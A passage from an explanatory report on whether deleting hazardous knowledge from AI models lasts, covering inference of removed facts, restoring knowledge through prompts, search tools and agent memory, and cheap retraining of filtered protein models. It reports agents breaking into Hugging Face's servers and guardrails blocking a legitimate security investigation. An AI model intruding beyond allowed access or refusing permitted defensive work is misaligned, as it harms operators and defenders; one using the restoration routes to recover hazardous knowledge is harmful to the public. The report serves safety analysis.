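GPT-3.5 located Paris from scattered distances, whereas these models couldn't combine two birth years. GPT-3.5 is probably a stronger model, but the tasks also differ in what training rewards. Treating City 50337 as Paris helps a model predict thousands of training statements, so training pushes it towards that conclusion. Concluding that Y was born in 2000 doesn't make anything in the birth-year data easier to predict. If this explanation is right, a removed fact is most likely to return during training when it would help the model predict a lot of the remaining text.

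Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked at what such training changes inside a model. They repeated the city and function tests, among others, on Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model. They fine-tuned it through a small set of added weights in one layer, and found that on most tasks these weights had almost the same effect on any text:

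h′ = h + v

Here h is the model's internal state and v is a fixed vector, called a steering vector. The researchers then trained only v, without the added weights, and added it wherever the city's code appeared. This worked at least as well as the fine-tuning.

Their explanation is that the model already has an internal representation of Tokyo, connected to everything it knows about the city, and training finds a vector that steers the code towards it. They call this a "fuzzy hypothesis", and one of their results complicates it. The obvious choice for v is the model's average state on the real name minus its state on the code. The trained vectors pointed in very different directions from this one, and they also differed between training runs.

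If the hypothesis is right, the city test is weaker evidence against knowledge blocking than it appears. GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris is and what people eat there, and the statements added only that City 50337 was another name for Paris. A model trained without a whole dangerous subject would have no such representation to steer towards, but a model that lacks only one link between two things it has learned well is much closer to GPT-3.5's situation.

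### From observations to the best explanation

Abduction, or inference to the best explanation, is another way to arrive at an unstated fact. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictional chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training text contained no examples of their answers. The researchers then put example answers in the prompt, as if GPT-4o had written them, and asked the model its name.

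After one or more German answers, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, up from 49% with no examples. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and seeing Axolotl's answers made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. The smaller GPT-4o mini failed on all three. This is only modest evidence of abduction, because just one of the six attempts succeeded, and it involved the name GPT-4o already gave most often without examples.

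### When the model can write out its steps

All these tests required the model to answer without writing out any intermediate steps. But current models routinely write out long chains of reasoning, and a user can ask any model to state what it knows before it answers. Once the model has written a fact down, the fact is part of its context, and even the models that Hu and colleagues tested could reason well about facts in their context.

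Hu and colleagues also trained the 13-billion-parameter model to state the relevant facts before answering. Its accuracy at comparing two people's birth years rose from 50.8% to 93.5%. On the other two kinds of question, it stayed near chance because the model could not recall the statement that linked the two people. The training text said that X was born in the same year as Y, and the model could not retrieve this when the question started from Y. A model can therefore combine facts in written reasoning that it would not combine silently, but only if it can recall them.

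Imran and colleagues point out that fairly simple classifiers can also monitor written reasoning, whereas silent inference is much harder to detect. The company hosting a model could stop an answer when the written steps approach a blocked fact, but nobody would be checking a copy on a private computer.

### Sixty-eight problems with no known answer

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence that models can reach results no source states. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. Bloom chose 68 that he considered both important and difficult, and the research organisation Epoch AI turned them into a test. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the results from September 2026. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt.

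OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Astra disproved one conjecture by finding a counterexample, which took 15 hours and cost $218, and proved another in 16 hours for $247. Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, and Astra solved three more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had been solved by anyone, with or without AI, by 29 October 2026. Many of these solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month.

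A model that seems to discover a result may have found it in an obscure paper, so the choice of open problems matters. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found existing papers that Bloom didn't know about, and Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". The mathematician Terence Tao warns in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* that this has happened several times. Similarly, if a model states a fact that a developer filtered out of its training data, the developer will have difficulty telling whether the model inferred the fact or learned it from a document the filter missed.

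The models in Epoch AI's test had no internet access, and the problems had no known solutions to copy. The models had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, so they didn't have to rely on their weights alone. They had to write each solution in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A proof that passes is correct unless the checking software has a fault.

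The results don't measure how often a model could rederive a deleted fact. Most of the problems Bloom picked had gone unsolved for decades, whereas somebody has already discovered the deleted fact, often much more easily. The Lean requirement also made the test harder. When another OpenAI model disproved a famous Erdős conjecture about distances between points, the written proof took 18 pages, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Both points suggest that models can rederive ordinary results much more often than 2 times in 68.

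Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, note that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas and techniques, and that even a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method. This makes it harder to block a result by removing the documents that state it. If a proof uses ten known techniques, each useful for many other purposes, a developer can remove every copy of the proof and still leave everything a capable model needs to find it again.

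### Facts that follow and facts that don't

This argument may not hold for measurements. A model that knows the axioms and earlier theorems has all the information it needs to derive a new theorem, but the result of a measurement may not follow from anything the model knows.

The difference can be written down. Let K be everything the model knows, and let W(K) be the set of all possible worlds in which K is true. For a missing quantity q, the values that K leaves open are

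C(K) = { q(w) : w ∈ W(K) }

Reasoning can in principle recover the missing value if C(K) has only one member. If it has several, reasoning can only narrow the value down to those candidates, however capable the model is.

Suppose a model has stored only that X, Y and Z were born in the same year. It can infer that Y and Z are the same age, but not which year they were born, because any year would fit the stored facts. If it then learns that X was born in 2000, it can work out the other two birth years. A developer who wanted to hide Z's birth year would therefore have to delete all three years or break the links between them.

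Being measurable does not put a quantity beyond the reach of reasoning. Anyone can measure the speed of sound in air, but it also follows from the air's pressure p, its density ρ and a constant γ, which is about 1.4 for air:

c = √(γp / ρ) = √(1.4 × 101,325 / 1.204) ≈ 343 metres per second

Deleting the speed of sound from a model that knows this formula and these figures would achieve very little. If the density were also missing, the model would have to derive it another way, such as from the gas laws, or estimate it. Whether a model can work out a deleted fact depends on what else it knows, so the same fact can be hard to recover in one model and easy in another.

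The main cases look like this:

| What is missing | Harmless example | What reasoning can do |
|---|---|---|
| A consequence of known facts | A theorem; the speed of sound | Restore it, if the model can find the derivation |
| A link between known things | Which city a code stands for | Restore it, given enough evidence |
| A cause that left ambiguous traces | Why the lawn is wet | Narrow it to candidates, such as rain or a sprinkler |
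| The result of an untried experiment | How well a new bread recipe rises | Estimate it from similar cases, sometimes badly |
| An arbitrary detail | A stranger's telephone number | Almost nothing |

A model may fail to work out even a fact in the first row. Astra failed to solve 66 of the 68 problems within the budget, although most of them presumably have an answer that follows from known mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that some conjectures may be exceptions, impossible to prove or disprove from the axioms that Lean uses.

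Deletion is most useful for the last two rows, because a model can't work out an arbitrary detail or a surprising experimental result once the fact and every document that reports it have been deleted. The melting point of gallium is an example, since the pattern in the periodic table gives a value that is wrong by hundreds of degrees. Some of the facts that Ghosal and colleagues' model could still produce without the relevant article presumably belong in the upper rows.

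### Why a confident guess may be wrong

When several candidates remain, a model will usually still give an answer, and it may sound certain. The Ankara failure suggests why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts out 95% confident that a coded Turkish city is Istanbul and 5% confident that it is Ankara. It then reads distances D that are ten times more likely if the city is Ankara. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, gives

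P(Ankara | D) = (10 × 0.05) / (10 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.34

The model would still answer Istanbul, with 66% confidence, although the evidence clearly favours Ankara. Its starting confidence causes the error because it reflects how often people write about Istanbul, which has no bearing on which city the code stands for. This is only an analogy, since nobody has shown that GPT-3.5 weighs evidence this way, but Treutlein and colleagues also blame a bias from the model's original training.

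In mathematics, a wrong guess does little harm because a program can reject it. Astra could submit a proof, see it fail and try again until the money ran out. To check a guess about the outcome of an experiment, somebody has to carry out the experiment, and a person who trusts a confident answer from the model may not realise that this is necessary.

The protection this gives depends on how many details are missing and whether people can test them one at a time. Suppose a bread recipe lacks five settings, such as the oven temperature and the rising time, and a model narrows each to four candidates. A baker who can judge each setting separately needs at most 20 trials. If the loaf succeeds only when all five settings are right, and the baker can't tell from a failed loaf which setting was wrong, finding the recipe could take up to 4⁵ = 1,024 trials.

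## Can the missing knowledge be brought back from outside?

People can restore a model's missing knowledge from existing text instead of rediscovering it by trial and error. They can put the relevant text in the model's prompt or, if they have the weights, train the model on it. Both methods take little computing power, and the main obstacle is usually getting hold of the right text.

### Forgetting the tiger

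Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that removal controls only what a model learns in training, while language models also learn from their prompts. Let M be the original model, X̂ the removed knowledge and M̂ the model after removal. The claim is that

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

With suitable text in the prompt, the cleaned model answers questions on the removed subject about as well as the original did. Researchers at Google DeepMind call this "ununlearning".

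They divide knowledge into axioms, the basic pieces, and theorems, the concepts built from them. Their harmless example has six axioms and three theorems:

- Something with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat.
- A cat that is big and striped is a tiger.
- Something big and striped that gallops is a zebra.

Suppose a developer doesn't want a model to reason about tigers and removes the concept perfectly. The model still has the concept of a cat, and the concepts "big" and "striped", which it also uses for zebras. A user can therefore restore the missing concept in one sentence, by writing that a tiger is a big striped cat. The developer could prevent this by also removing "striped", but then the model would lose the concept of a zebra too.

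This resembles the family tree, where a deleted mother's identity can be inferred from the remaining relatives, except that here the user supplies information the model lacks. A better removal method would not help, since even a model that had never read about tigers could follow the user's definition.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will need content filtering, which checks a model's inputs and outputs, even after exact removal. They limit this conclusion to cases where the developer wants the model to be unable to do something. Unlearning for privacy aims instead to end the influence of a person's data on the model, and it can achieve that whatever users later type.

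They don't expect filtering to catch every harmful request either. Whether a request is harmful can depend on its context, and a user can split a forbidden task into parts that look harmless. A refusal may even help the user by confirming that a particular combination is dangerous.

### What does the user gain?

*UnUnlearning* presents an argument but no experiments, and it leaves open how much a user gains by giving the model the missing information. If someone pastes in an encyclopedia article on Napoleon and asks where he was born, the model can answer, but the user could also find the answer by reading the article.

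The deductive closure Ω gives one way to separate the cases. Let K be the facts in the model, U the facts the user has, and R a set of rules. The facts that neither could derive alone are

G = Ω(K ∪ U, R) ∖ [Ω(K, R) ∪ Ω(U, R)]

If the user has the encyclopedia article, Napoleon's birthplace is in U, so it is not in G. Suppose instead that the user has only an old letter placing Letizia Bonaparte in Ajaccio on 15 August 1769. The model has stored that she was Napoleon's mother and that he was born that day, but not where either of them was. His birthplace is then in G, because working it out requires both the letter and the model's stored facts.

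The argument is therefore most worrying when a user has fragments that the model can join. It also has some force when the user has a complete document, because G counts facts without measuring how well the user understands them. A baker who has a Hungarian cookbook but can't read Hungarian still needs a translator, and may also need someone to explain why a loaf came out flat.

### Hints for forgotten algorithms

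Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested something close to this with 20 classic computer science algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. They made three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters each unlearn one algorithm at a time, then gave the model a programming problem that called for that algorithm. An attempt succeeded if the program passed its tests within a time limit, and the model could revise failed attempts.

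Each model worked with no hint, with a high-level hint about the approach, or with a step-by-step explanation in ordinary language. The average success rates over 128 attempts per algorithm and hint level were:

| Model | No hint | High-level hint | Step-by-step explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

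The high-level hint better represents a fragment, and it raised the success rate by only five to nine percentage points. The full explanation raised it far more, but a user who has one already has most of the answer, and the model turns it into a working program.

Results varied widely between algorithms. For nine of the 20, no model ever succeeded without a hint. For five of those nine, a high-level hint was enough for at least one model to succeed, though often at a low rate. The other four needed a full explanation of the steps. One of them was Strassen's algorithm, a fast way of multiplying matrices. Gemma never recovered it without a hint or with a high-level hint, but succeeded in 88.3% of attempts when given the steps.

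These results suggest that a vague fragment doesn't help a small model much with a hard problem. Larger models could benefit much more from the same hint, but the experiment didn't test them.

It is also unclear how much the hints taught the models. The unlearning was only approximate, so a hint could have helped a model recall knowledge it still had. A second experiment supports this suspicion. Zhao and colleagues left four models' weights unchanged and only prevented them from writing the algorithm's name. The models' success rates fell by an average of 23.2 percentage points, although they still had all the knowledge. Part of a hint's benefit may therefore come from restoring a cue.

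### Models that can't use what they are given

After unlearning, some models fail to answer questions even when the prompt contains the answer. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) applied six unlearning methods to two models that had learned about the fictional authors in TOFU. They then asked the models about the forgotten authors, with the correct information in the prompt.

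Unlearning reduced the performance of Gemma-2B-IT, a 2-billion-parameter model, by between 15.5% and 100%. Performance was close to zero after RMU, the method that scrambles a model's internal state on chosen subjects. When the RMU model was asked how one author drew on his native Kuwait, it repeated the syllable "den" over and over, even though the answer was directly above the question.

RMU has damaged the model's processing of the subject, which affects text in the prompt as well as facts in the weights. A model retrained without the subject could use the passage, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did with theirs. The RMU model therefore hasn't forgotten the subject in the intended sense, and its failure to use the passage only seems to contradict *UnUnlearning*.

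Peng and colleagues regard this as a defect because they are thinking of harmless material, such as a user's own records. They fixed it by adding a term to the training objective that keeps the unlearned model's answers close to the original model's whenever the information is in the prompt. With this term, the RMU models scored 0.99 and 0.97 out of 1, up from less than 0.05, and still failed to recall the authors when the prompt didn't supply the information.

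A developer worried about hazardous knowledge might prefer to keep the defect. But O'Brien and colleagues created a similar defect with circuit breaking, and it did not survive further training combined with supplied text.

### Search tools

So far the user has had to find the missing text. A search tool makes the fragment argument much stronger, because the user can ask a question without knowing what is missing, and the model can collect the pieces as well as join them.

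Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, measured the effect. They made models unlearn facts about famous people or the Harry Potter books with NPO, a standard unlearning method, and then connected them to tools such as web search. The scores measure how well the answers to questions about the forgotten material match the correct ones, so lower means better forgetting:

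| Model and subject | Original, no tools | Unlearned, no tools | Original, with tools | Unlearned, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B, famous people | 57.7 | 44.6 | 74.6 | 68.6 |
| Qwen-3-4B, Harry Potter | 37.9 | 9.7 | 43.3 | 29.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Harry Potter | 17.7 | 10.0 | 34.9 | 32.9 |

In two of the three cases, the unlearned model with tools did better than the original model did from memory. Unlearning also generally made the models use tools more often on the forgotten subjects, presumably because they could no longer answer directly.

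The researchers then trained the unlearned models not to look up the forgotten material. Another language model judged each attempt, giving +1 for a safe answer that revealed nothing, −2 for one that revealed the fact, and smaller penalties for searching for it. This training lowered the three scores with tools to 47.5, 15.8 and 22.4, all still above the scores without tools. The models now avoid searching much as a refusal-trained model avoids answering. Anyone with the weights may be able to train this behavior away, as they can with ordinary refusals.

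These subjects are unusually easy to look up. Thousands of pages state where a celebrity was born or what happens to Harry Potter, but a search engine may return nothing useful for an obscure technical detail. The experiment shows that removing a fact from the weights makes little difference if the fact is easy to find with a search, but it can't show how much hazardous knowledge is that easy to find.

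A company hosting the model controls the search tool, so it can remove certain pages from the results or check the results before the model reads them. Chen and colleagues focused on released models, where someone other than the developer chooses the tools.

### Agents that remember

Many agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) also keep notes between sessions. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists three places a removed fact can come from: the weights, the agent's stored memory, and its tools.

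Stored memory is hard to delete completely because an agent can keep the same information in several places. If a user once pasted in a travel guide to Corsica, the agent may have saved the conversation, summarized it, indexed the summary for search, and added "interested in Napoleon, born in Ajaccio" to the user's profile. Deleting the conversation leaves the summary, the index entry and the profile entry, like the paraphrased entries in Raeesi and Roed's audit.

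Lin and colleagues propose to judge an agent by its worst case:

Rec(A) = sup E[S(c, a)]

S measures how much of the forgotten knowledge appears when a user tries strategy a through route c. E averages this over the test questions, and "sup" takes the highest average across all combinations of route and strategy. Forgetting succeeds only if Rec(A) is below a small limit and the agent remains useful for everything else. This standard is sensible because blocking two routes perfectly does little good if a user can still recover the knowledge through the third.

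Their benchmark gives an agent weights, a memory and a small offline copy of the web, all based on the 200 TOFU authors. However, the memory and web pages used in the experiment appear to have contained nothing about the forgotten authors. If so, the experiment can't measure how much forgotten knowledge an agent would recover from them, and there is still little evidence on long-running agents.

### Training the knowledge back in

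Someone who has the weights can also put the knowledge back permanently. The most careful study of the cost concerns models of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually written as a string of letters, and a protein language model learns to fill in hidden letters much as a text model learns to predict words. Its loss on a protein of n letters is

L(x) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | all the other letters)

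Biologists use models trained on proteins to predict how proteins behave. Most developers release the weights, and some leave viral proteins out of the training data as a precaution.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues tested that precaution in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). The team, which includes researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, trained models of the ESM-2 design from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their full dataset had about 49.5 million proteins. The narrowest of their four filters removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the dataset. The widest removed all viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms, 4.8% of the dataset. They compared each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size.

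Filtering worked, and worked better on larger models. At 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102 and the widest by 0.161, while the loss on other proteins changed by no more than 0.008. A second test compared the models' predictions of how mutations affect a protein with laboratory measurements, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Increasing the model's size from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins by 0.196, but raised the score of a model trained without viral proteins by only 0.071. On non-viral proteins, both improved equally. In a third test, predicting which distant parts of a folded protein touch, the same filter lowered the largest model's score by 2.8 percentage points.

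The effect was less general than the averages suggest. One family of viruses accounted for about 78% of the largest model's increase in loss. The unfiltered models predicted that family unusually well, so filtering had more knowledge to remove there than elsewhere.

The narrower filters mostly affected only the virus families they removed, so models of this kind evidently learn little about one family from the others. This helps blocking, because few of the missing patterns could be inferred from the remaining data. However, further training on laboratory results for non-viral proteins alone closed 63% of the largest filtered model's original gap in predicting viral mutations. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

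### Eighty dollars

The researchers then trained the filtered models on the viral proteins they had missed, and counted a model as recovered once it matched its unfiltered twin. All sizes recovered on both of the first two tests. The most expensive case, the largest model's loss on viral proteins, needed between 14 and 24 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. An H100, a common AI chip, can perform 989 × 10¹² operations per second at its peak, and the researchers assumed that training uses 34% of this. The upper figure comes to

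24 × 10¹⁸ / (0.34 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 71,400 seconds ≈ 20 hours

At a rental price of $4 an hour, that is about $80. Converting the other results at the same rate gives:

| Parameters | To restore the loss on viral proteins | To restore mutation predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | under $0.20 | under $0.50 |
| 150 million | $1–1.50 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14–15 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 | $16–23 |

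Restoring the knowledge costs more in larger models because each training step takes more computation and because filtering leaves them further behind their unfiltered twins. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become an obstacle for much larger models. If it grew in proportion to size, restoring the knowledge in a model a hundred times larger than their largest would cost $5,000 to $8,000, which would deter a teenager but not an organisation. The trend is also uncertain, since they trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

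Recovering the models' performance on viral proteins slightly worsened their performance on non-viral ones, but the loss was a small fraction of the gain. Someone interested only in viral proteins would hardly notice it.

Scale, an AI company, describes earlier joint work with universities and safety groups on Evo 2, an open DNA model whose developers had also filtered its training data. It found that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it. The ESM-2 study is more informative about the effort recovery takes, because it includes matching models trained on unfiltered data, which show how much knowledge there was to recover.

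### Would a language model be as cheap to restore?

The computing cost seems similar. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' full 10,000-step retraining runs on a filtered language model would take about ten hours on a newer chip and cost $50. Describing the run by its number of steps makes the safeguard sound more durable than describing it by its price.

The two kinds of model differ most in their data. Biologists keep proteins in public databases, labelled by organism. A developer can use the labels to filter out viral proteins, and anyone else can use them to find those proteins. The $80 doesn't include the work of finding data. Hazardous text has no such catalogue. It is scattered among papers, reports and web pages, some of it is wrong, and recognising what matters may take expertise. Judging by the WMDP team's $200,000 bill, restoring a language model could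 cost far more than restoring a protein model, even if the computing cost were the same.

Protein models and language models also learn different things. ESM-2 recovers when it again predicts the patterns in a type of protein, and any large sample of that type contains those patterns. A fact that appears in only one document won't return unless the new training text includes that document or something else that implies the fact. A language model could regain a subject's vocabulary and general outline, and its loss might look fully recovered, while it still lacks the details that matter.

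Missing knowledge is easier to restore in language models than in the protein model ESM-2, because language models can use a relevant passage in the prompt without any training. The ESM-2 study did not test an equivalent, but it warns that filtering may protect less well in protein models that can look up related sequences.

As the researchers point out, none of the ESM-2 tests measures the ability to cause harm. The tests show that filtering removed some predictive skill and that training restored it, but not how dangerous that skill was.

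### What each route demands

The routes ask for different things:

| Route | Access to weights | Data | Skill | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put text in the prompt | No | The passage, or useful fragments of it | Recognising what is missing and judging the answer | Ordinary use of the model |
| Let the model search | No, if the host provides a search tool | None in hand, but the material must be findable | Judging the answer | Ordinary use of the model |
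| Retrain a model with suppressed knowledge | Yes | Sometimes only unrelated text | Training a model | Usually very little |
| Retrain a filtered model | Yes | A good collection on the missing subject | Training a model and choosing the data | About $50–80 of computing in the models studied, plus the cost of the data |

The third and fourth rows show that after a clean removal, such as filtering, anyone restoring the knowledge has to supply data on the subject. A model like REX can be restored without any biology text, since its biology score rose again after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. In the fourth row, the data is likely to be the largest expense. Maiwald and colleagues therefore recommend controlling access to dangerous data, or to the models themselves, alongside filtering, though most of the data on their own subject is already public.

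Removal also makes it easier for a host to screen the first two routes. A model with the knowledge in its weights can answer without being given the text, but after removal the text has to pass through the prompt or the search tool, where a classifier can look for it.

The table also understates the risk from retraining, because it lists costs per attempt. Every user who relies on the prompt has to find the text again. Retraining takes more skill and better data, but only one person has to do it. That person can post the restored model online, and anyone who downloads it gets the knowledge without needing the data, the skill or the $80.

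## How much of a dangerous capability consists of facts that can be listed?

A developer who removes knowledge from a model has to decide beforehand what the model must not know, which is harder than finding the right text to restore that knowledge later. Some hazardous knowledge consists of separate facts that an expert can write down, and deletion is well suited to these. But difficult laboratory work also takes judgement and manual skill, which can't be listed. Nobody has measured how much of a dangerous capability consists of each, and the one large trial with beginners in a real laboratory has two plausible interpretations.

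### What would go on the list?

Suppose a bakery wants a model that can't help anyone copy its best-known loaf. The knowledge involved is of several kinds:

| Kind of knowledge | Example | Can anyone list it? | What deletion achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare specific facts | How long this dough rests | Yes | A lot, if few sources give the figure |
| Textbook knowledge | Yeast produces gas | Yes | Little, unless the model becomes useless to all bakers |
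| Procedures and troubleshooting | Why a loaf came out flat | Only the written steps | Removes recipes, but not the ability to diagnose a fault |
| Hands-on skill | Feeling when dough is ready | Hardly | Almost nothing |
| New designs | A loaf nobody has baked | No | Nothing directly |

Blocking works best on rare, specific facts, because a model usually can't work out a detail that somebody had to measure. But the developer still needs an expert who knows which details matter, and attackers would have reason to steal the finished list.

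Troubleshooting is much harder to list. If a recipe has ten steps and each can go wrong in five ways, there are 50 single faults and 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs of faults at different steps. A baker who understands dough looks at the loaf and works out the likely cause instead of memorising 1,125 remedies. A model with the same understanding can do this too, without storing a separate entry for each remedy that could be deleted.

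Biologists need this skill as well. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, a researcher must work out why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix the next one, which textbooks alone can't teach. The article also reports results from the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 troubleshooting questions from the non-profit SecureBio. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% without human help.

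These scores show that models are good at troubleshooting, but they don't show how much of that ability depends on facts a developer could remove. The obvious way to find out is to give the test to two large models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered. The models need to be large because the small ones in most filtering studies would probably do badly either way.

Models can also carry out long tasks. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on work that combines biology with software, and reports that leading models match or exceed human experts. It notes that earlier question-and-answer tests had shown that models have expert-level knowledge, but not that they could use it over many steps. Similarly, a low score after removal on WMDP, which tests stand-in facts, is weak evidence about a model's ability to plan, write software and correct its mistakes. Any removal that leaves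 the model useful also leaves those general skills in place.

Hands-on skill is mostly outside the model already, so deletion can't remove it. A model can coach a beginner, but the beginner still needs the manual skill to do the work. Laboratory robots may reduce the need for that skill. In one *ABC-Bench* test, an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a robot, which successfully completed a laboratory procedure.

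### Designs that nobody has written down

A list of dangerous facts cannot include designs that don't exist yet. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced in August 2026 that generative AI had helped compose a complete working genome for the first time. Sixteen of the designs became viruses that infect and kill bacteria. *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from the American research organisation RAND, stresses that these viruses do not infect humans but treats the result as a warning.

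No search of the training data could have found those sixteen genomes, because nobody had written them yet. The developer of a design model can still remove the data that would teach the model the relevant patterns, as the developers of some protein models did with viral proteins. Removing that data blocks a subject, so it has the same drawbacks as other blocks on a subject.

Experts disagree about how soon such tools could produce something dangerous to people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2023 that AI might give step-by-step instructions for designing lethal pathogens within two to three years. The US National Academies suggested in March 2025 that current limitations ruled out the design of a pandemic pathogen in the near term (both cited in War on the Rocks, 2026). The August result came after both assessments, but designing a virus that infects bacteria falls far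 short of designing one that could cause a pandemic.

A language model may not need the design knowledge if it can operate a program that contains it, and deleting facts from the model would leave that program unchanged. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that agents could manage the initial interactions with such programs, and recommended further testing of the agents' design abilities.

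### The price of a wide block

Since a narrow list misses so much, a developer may prefer to block a whole subject. But dangerous and beneficial work use much of the same knowledge. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that the information used to make a biological weapon is also used to make vaccines and antidotes. Blocking the whole subject therefore harms legitimate work.

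One is the way the network stores knowledge. Unlearning a subject can damage knowledge that a model retrained without the subject would have kept. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) calls this collateral forgetting and shows mathematically, for two simple kinds of model, that it is concentrated on material close to what the developer removes. Linear regression, where the prediction for an input x is the dot product θ·x, makes the reason easy to see. If one training step pushes the model away from the right answer for an unwanted example x_f, its prediction for any other example x changes by

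Δ = η · r · (x_f · x)

Here η is the step size and r is the model's current error on the unwanted example. The dot product x_f · x is large when the two examples have similar features and zero when they have none in common. Unlearning virology should therefore damage the model's knowledge of immunology more than its knowledge of medieval history.

The other cause is that some legitimate work needs the blocked facts themselves. A vaccine researcher may ask for the exact fact that the developer wants to hide. Improving how the network stores knowledge can't help with that.

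### Can better separation lower the price?

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) studied the part of the damage that comes from the network. They tested whether unlearning does less harm when a model's representations of the unwanted subject are more distinct from its other representations.

They trained six models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same English Wikipedia articles. They applied SGTM, the method that steers labelled text into reserved weights, for a different share of each model's training, from 0% to 100%. They used it only to make biology more separate from other subjects, and didn't delete the reserved weights afterwards. Three measures of the models' internal states confirmed that SGTM increased this separation.

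The researchers then applied three ordinary unlearning methods to each model and compared the damage at the same level of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology. The table gives the rise in loss on other subjects in the least separated model, divided by the rise in the most separated ones:

| Unlearning method | What it does | Reduction in damage |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Trains against the answers the model is surest of | About 4 times |
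| RMU | Scrambles internal states on biology text | About 4 times |
| Weight divergence | Pushes the weights away from their original values | About 1.3 times |

The fourfold reduction is good evidence that separation makes unlearning less harmful, because the data and the unlearning methods stayed the same. But RMU's damage to other subjects was tiny in all six models, so reducing it fourfold has little practical value. For weight divergence, the differences between the models were within the range of error. Wybitul and colleagues also acknowledge that SGTM may have changed properties of the models other than separation.

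The results that matter most for dual-use knowledge are those for medicine, chemistry and earth science, which the researchers kept apart from the other subjects. Unlearning damaged these fields more than the rest, partly because the methods were not set up to protect them. Greater separation reduced the damage under two of the methods, but the results for RMU were less clear. All of these results come from small models. Wybitul also co-wrote the original gradient routing paper, so this work adds little to the number of independent groups with positive results.

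### When defenders need the same knowledge

Blocking has already hindered defenders in one computer security case. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the models' guardrails misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

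Those guardrails left the knowledge in the model, so their developer could make an exception for a trusted investigator. If the knowledge had been deleted, the investigators would have needed access to a complete version of the model, and quickly enough for an emergency.

Safeguards also limit legitimate work in biology. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic's Fable passes most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8, which the company considers safer for those subjects. A student asking about photosynthesis might therefore get a weaker answer because of a concern unrelated to plants. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) adds that Anthropic withholds its most capable model's protein design and other research abilities from general access, although protein design is useful for developing drugs.

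### A trial with 153 beginners

If a lack of facts were the main thing keeping a beginner from a dangerous result, a well-informed model should make a large difference. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test of this idea, which the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 using a harmless substitute for dangerous work.

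It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and assigned them at random to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one, with 77 people, could also use language models. These were the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resembled part of a virologist's work. The researchers gave them a fully equipped laboratory and a set of goals, but no instructions for reaching those goals. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them.

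Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence, and very few people completed it:

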